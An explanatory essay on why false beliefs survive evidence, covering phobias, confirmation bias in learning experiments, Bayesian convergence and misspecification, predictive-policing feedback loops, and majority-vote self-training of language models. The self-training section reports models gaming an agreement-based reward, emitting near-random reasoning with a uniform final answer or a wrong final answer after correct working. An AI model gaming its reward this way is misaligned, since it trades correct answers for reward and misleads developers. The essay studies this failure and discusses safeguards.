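The standard example is a phobia of dogs. On this account, the brain combines raw sensation with expectation before the person is aware of either, so what feels like plain sensation is already partly expectation. To someone who is sure that dogs are dangerous, a calm Rottweiler wagging its tail looks menacing. The person remembers the encounter as frightening and expects the next dog to be frightening too. Meeting many friendly dogs could therefore strengthen the fear.

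Mixing expectation into experience slows the correction of a belief but can't, on its own, reverse it. Suppose a man expects a dog's danger to be 9 out of 10, its actual danger is 1, and his experience is three quarters expectation and one quarter reality. He experiences the danger as 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 7, which is still less than he expected. With a learning rate of 0.2, his expectation falls from 9 to 8.6. If he had seen the dog accurately, it would have fallen to 7.4, four times as far.

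Critics of the idea make a similar objection from Bayes' rule. A strong prior makes an update smaller, but it does not turn evidence against a claim into evidence for it. Someone who is 99.9% sure that a dog is dangerous puts the odds at 999 to 1. If a friendly sign is three times as likely from a safe dog as from a dangerous one, each independent sign divides those odds by three, and seven of them lower the probability that the dog is dangerous to 31%. Nobody who applies the rule correctly, with the right likelihoods and a prior short of certainty, can get trapped this way.

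So something else has to go wrong, and the most convincing explanation is that the person counts the same opinion twice. Suppose a woman has met ten dogs, nine of them dangerous, so she gives the next dog a 90% chance of being dangerous. It wags its tail, which safe dogs do three times as often as dangerous ones. Her odds that it is dangerous fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, or 75%. That update is correct, and it is still sensible to keep away. But if she then records the dog as "dangerous", her record becomes ten out of eleven, or 91%, and she is more afraid of dogs after meeting a friendly one.

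She should have entered it as three quarters of a dangerous dog. That would make 9.75 out of eleven, or 89%, which is the answer Bayes' rule gives here. Her method counts even a dog she glimpses too briefly to learn anything about as dangerous, which raises the figure to 91%, when it should stay at exactly 90%.

She uses her old opinion twice, first to judge the dog, which is legitimate, and again when she counts that judgement as a new observation. Rabin and Schrag described the same error in teachers. A teacher can reasonably mark an unclear exam answer partly on what they know of the student, but it is a mistake to cite the mark afterwards as further evidence about the student. They also quote a story by the philosopher Karl Popper, who in 1919 told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it at once,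 without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now count this case as well, making his experience thousand-and-one-fold.

Limited memory makes the error easier to make, because a conclusion takes less memory to store than the observations behind it. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues tested how people come to trust financial advisers, and their results support models in which people with limited memory interpret unclear signals as confirming what they currently believe.

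The critics are right that a strong prior is not itself a fault, and that the fault would have to be counting the same evidence twice. But the trapped-prior account may still describe people well. A recruiter who keeps notes of what each employee did can go back and judge them afresh. Someone with a phobia has no record of the dog that fear hasn't already coloured, so the advice to count the evidence only once is hard to follow.

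Panic adds a further difficulty because it is itself a bad experience. Although the belief "dogs will hurt me" is false, a patient who spends an hour panicking in a room with a gentle dog has confirmed another belief, "being near dogs is awful", and the dog's good behaviour does nothing to refute it. This would explain why therapists often start with photographs and work up slowly, so that the patient stays calm.

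### Learning more from results that favour one's choice

Experience can strengthen a false belief through double-counting, or through a higher learning rate for welcome results than for unwelcome ones. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, tested for the second with a game. Participants chose repeatedly between two symbols, each of which won or lost a point with a fixed probability. In the first experiment, 20 people saw only the result of the symbol they chose. In the second, another 20 also saw the result they would have got from the other symbol. The researchers then estimated the learning rates that best explained each person's choices.

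In the first experiment, people learned more from results that were better than expected than from results that were worse. This could reflect either optimism or a bias toward results that confirmed their choices. The second experiment separated the two explanations, because an optimist should also learn more from good results for the symbol they rejected. Instead, participants learned more when the chosen symbol did well and when the rejected one did badly, both of which supported their choice.

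Suppose two symbols each win a point half the time and lose a point half the time, so both are worth 0. A learner sees every result from both, and uses a learning rate of 0.3 for results that favour its current choice and 0.1 for results that count against it. Its estimate Q for the chosen symbol settles, on average, where the upward and downward updates balance: 0.3 × (1 − Q) = 0.1 × (Q + 1), which gives Q = 0.5. By the same reasoning, its estimate for the rejected symbol settles at −0.5, so the learner values one of two identical symbols a full point above the other.

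Participants with a larger asymmetry settled more firmly on one of two equally good symbols. They also performed worse when the better symbol became the worse one halfway through a block of trials. This was also true in the second experiment, where they could see the rejected symbol winning.

*Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* reports four experiments in which the asymmetry appeared when people chose freely but not when the experimenters chose for them. This suggests that people are protecting their own decisions rather than just enjoying good news.

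### Or just repeating themselves

A simpler explanation is that people may tend to repeat choices. Someone who loses a point and picks the same symbol again might have discounted the loss or might be acting out of habit. If researchers fit a model without a term for habit, the repetition will show up as a low learning rate for losses.

Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, ran a version of the same game online with 143 people. They found the usual asymmetry when they left habit out of the analysis, but it disappeared when they included a tendency to repeat choices, built up over many past trials. Palminteri and colleagues had considered repetition of only the most recent choice. When Sugawara and Katahira reanalyzed their data with the longer-term tendency included, the asymmetry vanished from the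 first experiment and shrank in the second, where a weak overall effect remained. An asymmetry also remained in a third dataset, from a different task, but those participants had learned more from bad results than from good ones.

In reply, *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023) pooled nine experiments with 363 people. Allowing for a gradually formed habit of repeating choices made the bias significantly smaller, but it remained in most of the experiments and in the pooled results.

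The method both sides relied on has a flaw, so the matter remains unsettled. In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025) simulated learners who learned equally from all results but tended to repeat their choices. When they fitted the model that includes both habit and asymmetry, the fit showed an asymmetry that the simulated learners did not have. More data reduce this error, but in one simulated task it took about 7,000 trials to disappear, and real experiments of this kind usually have 200 to 400.

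Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore tested whether the asymmetry in real participants was larger than the false one that habit alone would produce. It was larger in five of ten published experiments, and in four when measured relative to how fast people learn overall. Palminteri and colleagues' second experiment showed a larger asymmetry on both measures, while their first experiment and Sugawara and Katahira's data did so on neither. Taken together, the ten experiments still showed a real asymmetry.

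The bias probably exists, but it is smaller than the early studies suggested, and a single experiment can't measure it reliably. Estimates also depend on what researchers assume about people's starting expectations. In *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* (2023), participants seemed to learn equally from good and bad results, but appeared to learn more from bad ones once the analysis allowed for different starting expectations. An asymmetry is not always harmful, since in some conditions a learner who gives good and bad results unequal weight earns more than one who weights them equally.

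### Expecting pain

In these games, a player's expectations don't change whether a point was won, but expectations can change how much pain a person feels. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* (Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues, 2026) examines together how expectation changes an experience and how people then learn from the changed experience.

In one study, 111 people did three tasks over three days. In one task, participants felt heat of 48, 49 or 50 °C on the forearm. In another, they watched videos of people in pain and judged their pain, and in the third they rotated objects in their heads and rated the effort. Before each trial, participants saw ten dots, which the researchers said were earlier participants' ratings of the same stimulus. The dots were in fact random, clustered around a high or low value unrelated to the stimulus that followed.

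Participants said what they expected, went through the trial and rated it. They gave higher ratings after high dots than after low dots, in all three tasks and at every level of intensity. They reported more pain from the same temperature if they believed it had hurt other people.

An unbiased learner should have gradually learned that the dots were uninformative. Yet over up to 72 trials in each task, the dots' effect on participants' ratings faded only modestly and was still substantial at the end. The gap between what participants expected after high dots and after low dots narrowed in the heat task but did not change reliably in the other two.

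Yazdanpanah and colleagues found a likely reason in how people revised their expectations. After high dots, participants adjusted more when the heat was worse than expected, and after low dots, they adjusted more when it was milder. In all three tasks, they learned more when the heat differed from their expectations in the direction the dots had suggested.

In the model that fitted best, expectation made up about a fifth of each rating and the stimulus the rest. As with the dog, an influence of that size slows learning without stopping it. But learning can stop if people learn faster from results that agree with the dots. Suppose they learn three times as fast from those results, and that three equally common stimuli would be rated 40, 50 and 60 without any influence from expectation. In a simplified version of the model, the expectation after high dots then settles at 54, where the upward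 pull from the 60 stimulus (3 × 6 = 18) balances the downward pull from the other two (4 + 14 = 18). The expectation after low dots settles at 46. The 8-point gap never closes, and since expectation is a fifth of the experience, the same stimulus keeps feeling 1.6 points worse after high dots. With equal learning rates, both expectations would settle at 50.

This is partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a person who expects more pain does feel somewhat more. The expectation is then partly correct about the pain, though wrong about the heat.

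The effect may have lasted for other reasons. Each trial showed new dots, supposedly from people who had faced the same stimulus, so participants had to work out that the whole source was unreliable, which is harder than correcting a single belief. The effect would also last if participants simply copied the dots every time. A model of such copying, with no learning, fitted worse overall but described some participants in the video and effort tasks. The ratings were self-reports, with no reward for accuracy. The researchers doubt that participants were only trying to please them, because ratings rose with the stimulus's actual intensity and earlier studies with similar cues found changes in bodily responses too.

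People who were strongly swayed by the dots in one task tended to be swayed in the others, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.54. The asymmetry in learning was much less consistent across tasks. It may depend on the situation, or 72 trials may only be too few to measure it well in one person.

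## When does more evidence fail to correct a false assumption?

Several of the learners described so far became more confident in a false belief while evidence against it kept arriving. Two classic theorems seem to rule this out. People often summarize them as "with enough data, everyone converges on the truth".

Joseph Doob proved the first result in 1949, and *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives the exact statement. Suppose the true hypothesis is drawn at random from the learner's own prior and then generates independent observations. If different hypotheses imply different patterns of observations, the learner's posterior will, with probability 1, concentrate around the true hypothesis as observations accumulate. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the second result in 1962, about two people with different priors who see the same data. If neither rules out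 anything the other thinks possible, each can be sure in advance that their forecasts will eventually agree.

Shared evidence can bring very different starting beliefs close together. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One starts out expecting 11% heads and the other 89%. After 600 flips, both expect about 64%.

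Doob's theorem assumes that the true value is drawn from the learner's own prior. A learner who puts all their probability on one value satisfies the theorem but stays wrong forever if the true value is different. Miller replies that, with a sensible prior, true values that the learner would never converge on are very rare in ordinary problems, but he accepts that no one can use the theorem to tell whether a particular value is one of them.

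A Bayesian learner, then, can be sure of reaching the truth only if four conditions hold. The learner must have thought of the true hypothesis and must not have ruled it out. The competing hypotheses must imply different evidence, and informative evidence must keep arriving whatever the learner comes to believe.

### Ruling the truth out

Bayes' rule works by multiplication, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there:

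posterior odds = likelihood ratio × 0 = 0

Unlike a probability of zero, a tiny probability can grow with evidence. The person who was 99.9% sure that a dog was dangerous needed only seven friendly signs to conclude that it was probably safe. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to keep zero for logical impossibilities "Cromwell's rule", after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken.

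QuantEcon's lecture describes two people who break the rule. One is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time, and the other is certain that it lands heads 75% of the time. However many flips they watch together, their forecasts for the next one will stay 45 percentage points apart.

### Never having thought of it

Few people would deliberately assign a hypothesis zero probability, but they do so in effect when they never think of it. Statisticians call a model misspecified when its set of hypotheses leaves out the truth.

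Suppose the recruiter now gives fair assignments and judges the projects fairly. She still considers only her two original possibilities, that the college's graduates are weak (25% strong projects) or ordinary (50%), but the true rate is 35%. If she starts undecided, then after 100 projects, about 35 of them strong, she puts the odds that the graduates are weak at about 8 to 1. After 500 projects, she puts the odds at about 35,000 to 1 in favor of the incorrect 25% rate.

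Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where such a learner ends up. Under certain conditions, belief confines itself to a set of surviving hypotheses. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this to much richer models, showing that belief gathers around the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This is a measure of how badly a hypothesis fits:

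divergence = Σ true probability × ln(true probability / hypothesised probability)

The sum runs over the possible results. For the 25% hypothesis it is 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.25) + 0.65 × ln(0.65/0.75), or about 0.025, and for the 50% hypothesis it is about 0.046. The recruiter settles on the 25% hypothesis because its sum is smaller, even though both hypotheses are wrong.

Berk also showed that belief may never settle. If the true rate were about 36.9%, her two hypotheses would fit equally badly, and she would forever swing between being nearly certain of one and nearly certain of the other.

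She could catch this mistake. Her favoured hypothesis predicts 125 strong projects out of 500, and she has seen about 175, which is far more than chance would plausibly produce. But applying Bayes' rule will never reveal this, because it only compares her hypotheses with one another, so she has to check separately whether any of them fits the data.

### Explanations that fit equally well

Sometimes the learner has considered the true explanation, but the evidence can't distinguish it from others. Suppose a graduate's results are the sum of their ability and the support they get, and the recruiter sees only the total. If the total averages 5, an ability of 4 with support of 1 fits exactly as well as an ability of 1 with support of 4. A careful Bayesian would learn the total but stay unsure how much of it comes from ability and how much from support.

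People may not be that careful. In *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics*, Ellis and Spiegler (2024) model a researcher who estimates two parts of a total by fixing one at its best current estimate, using the next result to update the other, and then swapping. She learns the total correctly, but she also becomes completely confident about each part, and with probability 1 she is wrong about both. Early results permanently affect which wrong answer she reaches. Ellis and Spiegler compare this to "calibration" in macroeconomics, where researchers assign values to some of a model's parameters to estimate the rest.

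### Evidence that depends on what the learner does

The recruiter who stopped hiring from the college and the gambler who abandoned the better option may both have had the right hypothesis among those they considered. In 1993 the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine analysed such situations as self-confirming equilibria. In a self-confirming equilibrium, everyone does what seems best given their beliefs, and those beliefs match everything they observe but can be wrong about what would happen if anyone acted differently.

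Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, combined this idea with Berk's. A Berk–Nash equilibrium has two requirements:

- The learner's behaviour is optimal given the learner's belief.
- The belief is the best-fitting of the hypotheses the learner considers, judged on the data that this behaviour produces.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of Bayesian learners with wrong models settles down, it settles in a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Self-confirming equilibrium is the special case of Berk–Nash equilibrium in which the learner's hypotheses include the truth.

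One of their examples builds on a story told by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises the performance, then watches another. The two performances are independent, and the instructor's comments have no effect. A bad performance therefore tends to come before a better one, and a good performance before a worse one, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The instructor doesn't know about this, and assumes that the second performance would match the first except for the effects of her comments and luck.

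She begins honestly, criticising below-average performances and praising the rest. The students she criticises improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average, and those she praises decline by 0.8, so she concludes that criticism works and praise does harm. She dislikes criticising good work, and she dislikes bigger lies more, but she now thinks some lies are worth telling. If the discomfort is 1.81 times the size of the lie, she starts criticising everything up to 0.88 standard deviations above average. She now praises only the best performances, which are followed by the largest declines, so praise looks worse than before. She raises her cutoff to 0.97, and eventually to 1. By then she criticises 84% of students and believes that praise lowers their next performance by 1.5 standard deviations.

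Observing more students won't help the instructor. Esponda and Pouzo note that she would learn that her comments have no effect if she allowed for the possibility that the first performance may not carry over to the second. A different kind of evidence would also help. If she tossed a coin to decide whether to praise or criticise, both groups would on average start from the same level and show no change, so she would estimate both effects at zero without learning about regression to the mean.

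### Blaming the team

The instructor is wrong about the thing she is studying. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) shows how a fixed error about one thing can also distort what someone learns about another. The paper's overconfident learner breaks Cromwell's rule by being certain of an ability he doesn't have.

Suppose a manager's ability is 50 but he is sure it is 60. His team's ability is also 50, which he initially gets right. He has to decide how much autonomy to give them, and the best amount equals their ability. In a simple version of the model:

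output = his ability + team's ability − ½ × |autonomy − team's ability|

He allows autonomy of 50 and expects output of 110, but on average he gets 100. Since he won't doubt himself, he concludes that the team is worse than he thought. A team rating of 43.3 would explain the result, because he would then have lost 3.3 by allowing slightly too much autonomy: 60 + 43.3 − 3.3 = 100. So he mistakenly cuts their autonomy to 43.3, and output falls. The table shows how this continues if he keeps each level of autonomy long enough for luck to average out.

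| Autonomy he allows | Average output | Team rating that explains it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 43.3 |
| 43.3 | 96.7 | 38.9 |
| 38.9 | 94.4 | 35.9 |
| … | … | … |
| 30 | 90 | 30 |

He stops at 30 because he expects an output of 60 + 30 = 90 and gets 90. If company policy had fixed autonomy at 50, he would have stayed at a rating of 43.3 and an output of 100, so his freedom to act on what he learned made both his belief and his results worse.

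Higher stakes make things even worse. If the penalty for the wrong level of autonomy is 0.8 per point instead of 0.5, he ends up rating the team at 0 and producing 60, because his mistakes do more damage and he has to believe the team is worse to explain it.

Further evidence partly corrects an underconfident manager's view of his team. If he thinks his ability is 40, output of 100 is better than he expected, so he raises his rating of the team to 70. He then gives them too much autonomy and output drops to 90, which brings his rating back to 56.7, where it stays. Overrating the team lowers output, which leads him to reduce the rating, whereas the overconfident manager underrates his team and the disappointing output that results seems to confirm his low rating.

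The check that would have caught the recruiter's mistake fails for the overconfident learner. Heidhues and colleagues prove that in the long run this learner's surprises have the same distribution as ordinary luck, so they don't look suspicious.

*Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* (Götte and Kozakiewicz, 2022) tested this on 171 men, mostly students. The men took an IQ test, estimated their rank, and then repeatedly guessed a hidden number between −10 and 10. After each guess they saw a score that depended on their rank, the hidden number and how close the guess was. The overconfident men's second guesses were 3.7 too low on average, their third 4.2 and their fourth 4.5. Underconfident men's guesses were 2.8 too high and then 1.3 too high, while men who had judged their rank correctly showed no such drift. In control rounds, where later feedback did not depend on the later guesses,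 Götte and Kozakiewicz did not find the same downward drift.

This is good evidence that the loop exists, though the effect was about 40% smaller than the model predicts, and the last step, from 4.2 to 4.5, could be due to chance. One reason for the shortfall is that some men revised their view of themselves, although almost 80% of the overconfident ones stayed overconfident. People drifted less when the score depended on a stranger's IQ rank, partly because they were more willing to lower their opinion of the stranger.

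### Research communities

Ellis and Spiegler mainly study how whole fields learn. Researchers usually need an identifying assumption, meaning one that would let enough data settle the question. For example, a study of how good teachers affect test scores may assume that schools assign pupils to teachers at random. Such assumptions are rarely exactly true. In the model, the research community uses its current beliefs to estimate how much a study's flawed assumption would distort the results. If the distortion looks too large, the community ignores the study. Otherwise, it accepts the study and updates its beliefs as if the assumption were exactly true.

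Suppose a research community wants to measure altruism with experiments in which subjects also want to look good to the experimenter. True altruism is 2 on some scale, and the wish to look good adds 3 if the design doesn't control for it. Good designs remove most of this distortion but never all of it. If a tenth of it remains, on average, in the accepted studies, the community becomes certain that altruism is 2.3. Its standards rise as its estimate becomes more precise, because small distortions then matter more. The higher standards slow research and make the accepted studies cleaner, but they never remove all the distortion.

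The final answer can also depend on what the community believed at the start. Suppose that in another experiment 90% of people share money if the design is clean and 10% do if it is completely contaminated, with studies spread evenly between these extremes. The community wrongly assumes that 50% share in a completely contaminated study. If it currently believes that 50% of people share, it expects contamination to make no difference, so it accepts every study, and the results average 50%. If it believes that 86% share, it expects contamination to lower the results substantially, so it accepts only fairly clean studies, such as those with up to 10% contamination, which average 86%. Either belief sustains itself, and luck early on can decide which one the community ends up with.

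Using a favourite method can also entrench its assumptions. While researchers assume that one factor has no effect, they learn nothing about that factor. They may also attribute any effect it does have to a second factor, one that a rival method assumes has no effect, which makes the rival method look less plausible.

Ellis and Spiegler admit that treating accepted assumptions as certain is extreme, and that real researchers would keep some doubt. But they point out that the bias comes partly from judging each study alone. Suppose the community knew that one set of altruism studies picked up a tenth of the effect of wanting to look good, and another set picked up half. If the sets averaged 2.3 and 3.5, the additional four-tenths of the effect would account for the difference of 1.2, so the full effect would be 3 and altruism would be 2. The community could then learn from studies it would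 otherwise have rejected as too contaminated.

### Throwing away weak evidence

A learner can also ignore evidence because each piece seems too small to matter. According to Compte (2023), in *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs*, this could explain why some maternity nurses believe that a full moon brings more births, despite seeing plenty of evidence against it.

Suppose one night in ten is busy, and the nurse wonders whether the figure is two in ten at full moon. If the theory is true, a busy full-moon night is twice as likely and a quiet one is slightly less likely (0.8 instead of 0.9, a likelihood ratio of 0.89). If the moon has no effect, 100 full-moon nights will include about 10 busy ones and 90 quiet ones. If she counts all of them, the odds in favour of the theory fall by a factor of about 40. If she ignores the quiet nights as uninformative, the odds rise by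 a factor of about 1,000.

Unlike the misreading in the previous section, this error doesn't depend on her prior beliefs, so a sceptic who also ignored weak evidence would end up convinced. Compte's agents have limited memories and use one rule for many problems, and ignoring weak evidence helps them on most of these. It misleads them when one theory produces rare but strong evidence and the other produces frequent but weak evidence. They make this mistake because they don't know what they have ignored. An agent who did would give the strong evidence less weight.

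Processing evidence in batches helps. If two of twenty full-moon nights are busy, the twenty nights together count against the theory by about 2 to 1, as strongly as a single busy night counts for it. A nurse who reviewed her records once every twenty full moons would therefore see evidence strong enough to notice.

### Supplying what is missing

In all these cases, more of the same evidence is useless or harmful. A countermeasure has to add a hypothesis the learner lacks or evidence the learner hasn't received or hasn't counted, and the overconfident manager may need both the hypothesis and the evidence.

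Suppose a colleague persuades him that his ability might be 50. He can't tell from his recent results whether it is, because with autonomy at 30, a manager of ability 60 with a team of 30 would produce 90, and so would a manager of ability 50 with a team of 50.

Now suppose that nobody questions his ability, but head office makes him try autonomy levels of 30, 50 and 70 for equal periods. Output averages 90, 100 and 90. If he still insists that he is a 60, his best-fitting rating of the team (by least squares) rises from 30 to about 43. That is much closer but still wrong, and no rating of the team fits all three results. If he has also listened to his colleague, he can fit all three exactly by rating both himself and the team at 50.

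## What happens when a system learns from data it helped to produce?

The overconfident manager's own decisions lowered output, and he then learned from that output. A machine-learning system is in a similar position when its predictions affect the data later used to retrain it.

Predictive policing is the standard example. The software uses records of past crime to recommend where to send officers. Some of those records come from residents' reports, but others come from crimes that officers discover on patrol, and officers can't discover crimes in places they don't visit. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analyzed the consequences in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*.

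### Patrols go where patrols have been

Their model is an urn that holds a red ball for each crime recorded in area A and a black ball for each crime recorded in area B. Each day has three steps:

1. The department draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back.
2. An officer patrols the area of that colour.
3. If the officer discovers a crime there, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

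The proportion of red balls is therefore both the record of past crime and the chance that the officer visits A tomorrow.

If the two areas have the same crime rate, patrols still settle into a random split, not necessarily the even one we would hope for, that depends on the starting balls and early luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely, from nearly all patrols in A to nearly all in B.

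If the crime rates in two areas differ at all, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, officers have a 10% chance of discovering a crime on each visit to area A and an 11% chance in area B. They think patrols should be proportional to crime, which would give B 52.4% of them.

As a simple example, the department could divide each quarter's patrols in proportion to the previous quarter's discoveries. It starts with 1,000 patrols in each area, which discover 100 crimes in A and 110 in B. B therefore gets 52.4% of the next quarter's patrols, which is correct, and the department should stop adjusting there. But B now has more patrols as well as more crime, so its discoveries are 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times A's, and its share rises to 54.8%. The ratio grows by another factor of 1.1 each quarter because the department keeps counting the same small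 difference in crime as if it were new. B has 72% of patrols after ten quarters, 90% after 23 and 99% after 48.

The speed of the drift depends on how long the department keeps its records. If it never discards any, as in the basic urn, B's count has to grow by a factor of about 31 billion before B goes from half of the records to 90%. With such similar crime rates, the total takeover is then a mathematical limit that no city would reach. Discarding old records makes the drift much faster.

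Larger differences also speed it up. Ensign and colleagues ran a version in which old records fade, using drug crime figures for Oakland, California, from an earlier study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The two areas with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. Estimates of actual drug use implied that the first should get 56.7% of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting practically all of them. The starting records could also be misleading. A randomly chosen neighbourhood had only 7 recorded incidents, although its estimated drug use was nearly two thirds of that in the area with 609.

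Crimes reported by residents help because they enter the records no matter where officers patrol. If these reports count equally with crimes that officers discover, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of the patrols, which is much closer to 56.7%. This assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate in both areas.

### Correcting for patrols

The software goes wrong because it uses the number of discoveries without allowing for the number of patrols. Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding discoveries at random, in proportion to the share of patrols an area gets. Suppose A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols and B gets 100, and officers discover 90 crimes in A and 11 in B. The department discards 90% of A's discoveries, leaving 9, and 10% of B's, leaving 9.9. The ratio is again 10 to 11, which matches the discoveries per patrol in each area.

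A department can do this without changing the software. In simulations, the correction brought the urn to the right shares. The predictions of PredPol, a commercial system, remained noisy but fluctuated around the right shares once corrected.

An area without patrols produces no discoveries to reweight, so the department still has to send some patrols everywhere, for instance as random audits. The method also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they overlook offences in one area that they would record in another, the corrected data will still contain that difference. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution might fail in such cases. The American Mathematical Society quotes Lum and Isaac's remark that such software is "predicting future policing, not future crime", and objects more broadly that adjusting one algorithm can't fix predictions based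 on current crime reports.

In the urn model, patrols change the records but not the amount of crime, whereas other systems change how the people they assess behave. Microsoft Research gives the example of a university that admits students by test score, starting with a cutoff of 1400 for everyone. In one group, qualified students score above 1200, and in another they score above 1500. Students in the first group who expect to score below 1400 have less reason to work towards qualifying, so fewer do. The next year, the university sees fewer qualified applicants with scores between 1200 and 1500 and raises its cutoff to 1500, which discourages the first group further.

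This is a self-fulfilling prophecy, so better sampling would not reveal a mistake. A separate cutoff for each group can help, but it can also entrench a group's low qualification rate if scores don't identify qualified students perfectly. In the model, subsidising the cost of becoming qualified worked whether or not the scores were perfect.

### Training on one's own answers

In self-training, a model's own predictions become the labels it learns from. With language models, this often takes the form of a majority vote. The model answers the same question many times, the training program treats the most common answer as correct, and it rewards every response that agrees. Nobody has to know the true answer, which is attractive when labels are expensive or when the questions are too hard for people. (An AI agent can also recycle its mistakes without retraining, by saving them to memory.)

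*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual justification. If the samples are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of samples grows. The same mathematics works against a model that is usually wrong. Suppose it gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. The chance that the majority of 65 samples is wrong is:

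Σ C(65, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁶⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.95, summed from k = 33 to k = 65

C(65, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of 65. The training program therefore rewards the wrong answer about 19 times out of 20.

Each reward also makes the next mistake more likely. In the simplest version of the training rule studied by Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, an answer that wins a fraction f of the votes against a single rival gains this much in log-odds:

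gain = 2 × step size × f × (1 − f)

With a step size of 0.1, the wrong answer, which got 60% of the votes, rises in probability from 60% to 61.1%. The chance that the wrong answer wins the next vote then rises from 95% to about 97%. According to a proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), this kind of training drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is right, so this model, which was right 40% of the time, would end up never being right.

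However, this depends on the model often repeating the same wrong answer. If the model is still right only 40% of the time but spreads its mistakes evenly over six wrong answers, each gets about 10% of the votes. The right answer then wins more than 99.9% of the time.

### When self-training works

Self-training often works well at first. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on three sets of problems, using 32 answers per question. At its peak, accuracy on new problems had roughly doubled. For two of the sets, that peak essentially matched the peak from training on true answers.

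On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training on true answers kept improving the model. Agreement among the answers rose sharply as accuracy fell, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This strategy earns the highest possible reward when the reward depends only on agreement among the model's answers.

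*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that, after 846 training steps, correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a question about a spinning wheel, and received full reward both times.

Collapse affects the whole model, but a wrong answer to a single question can also become permanent. Hwang and colleagues studied this by training small models on multiple-choice questions. They counted a question as decided once one answer reached 95% probability. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, no other answer overtook that answer on any of 1,792 decided questions.

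When two answers start close together, chance in a few early votes can decide which one wins, as it did for the recruiter who misread contrary evidence. Training on one answer also changes the probabilities of the others, because they share the model's parameters, and this can favour the runner-up. Before training, Hwang and colleagues predicted the winners more accurately than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. Such predictions could help developers identify the questions whose outcomes can still be changed and use their limited supply of true answers on those.

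Wrong votes do much less damage when a model trains on a large batch of questions at once, as it normally does. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and the other questions in the batch accounted for the rest. The combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of the 76 questions where the majority vote was wrong.

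This works because errors on unrelated questions push the model in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out. To test this explanation, Wilson and colleagues corrupted true labels in two ways and compared the direction of each resulting update with that of the correct update. A score of 1 means the directions are the same, and a negative score means the update points away from the correct one. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the score at about 1. Flipping 20% by a shared rule, which penalised long correct responses and rewarded short incorrect ones, reduced it to 0.29, and flipping about 31% by that rule reduced it to −0.13.

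The results of Hwang and Wilson are compatible because the two studies repeated questions at very different rates. Hwang and colleagues trained repeatedly on one question, or on sets of up to 64, so a wrong majority answer could be reinforced many times. Wilson and colleagues used 256 questions per step from a set of about 29,000, for only 20 steps in the runs they analysed, so most questions came up at most once. Even then, majority accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose less with self-training (from 74.7% to 77.2%) than with true answers (to 84.5%). Wilson and colleagues expect self-training to do worst where a model has the same misconception about many questions.

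*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that training on a small set of questions prevents the whole model from collapsing, even when every majority answer starts out wrong. On larger sets, every method tested that relied only on the model's own outputs improved the model at first and later made it worse. When the decline began depended mainly on which answers the model already tended to give. A small set may therefore protect a model's general ability while still entrenching wrong answers to some of the questions in the set.

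Developers have several ways to delay or prevent the damage. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small set of questions with known answers to detect when performance peaks. *Co-rewarding* (2025) stayed stable where three self-rewarding methods collapsed, by checking answers to each question against answers to a rephrased version. Other methods monitor whether the right answer is disappearing from the votes. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes, such safeguards still tie the reward to the model's own answers. A misconception that survives rephrasing would pass Co-rewarding's check, though known answers could expose it. He, Zuo and colleagues found early evidence that improvement can continue without collapse when checks come from outside the model's own preferences, which is possible when an answer is easier to verify than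 to produce.

### People who learn from a biased AI

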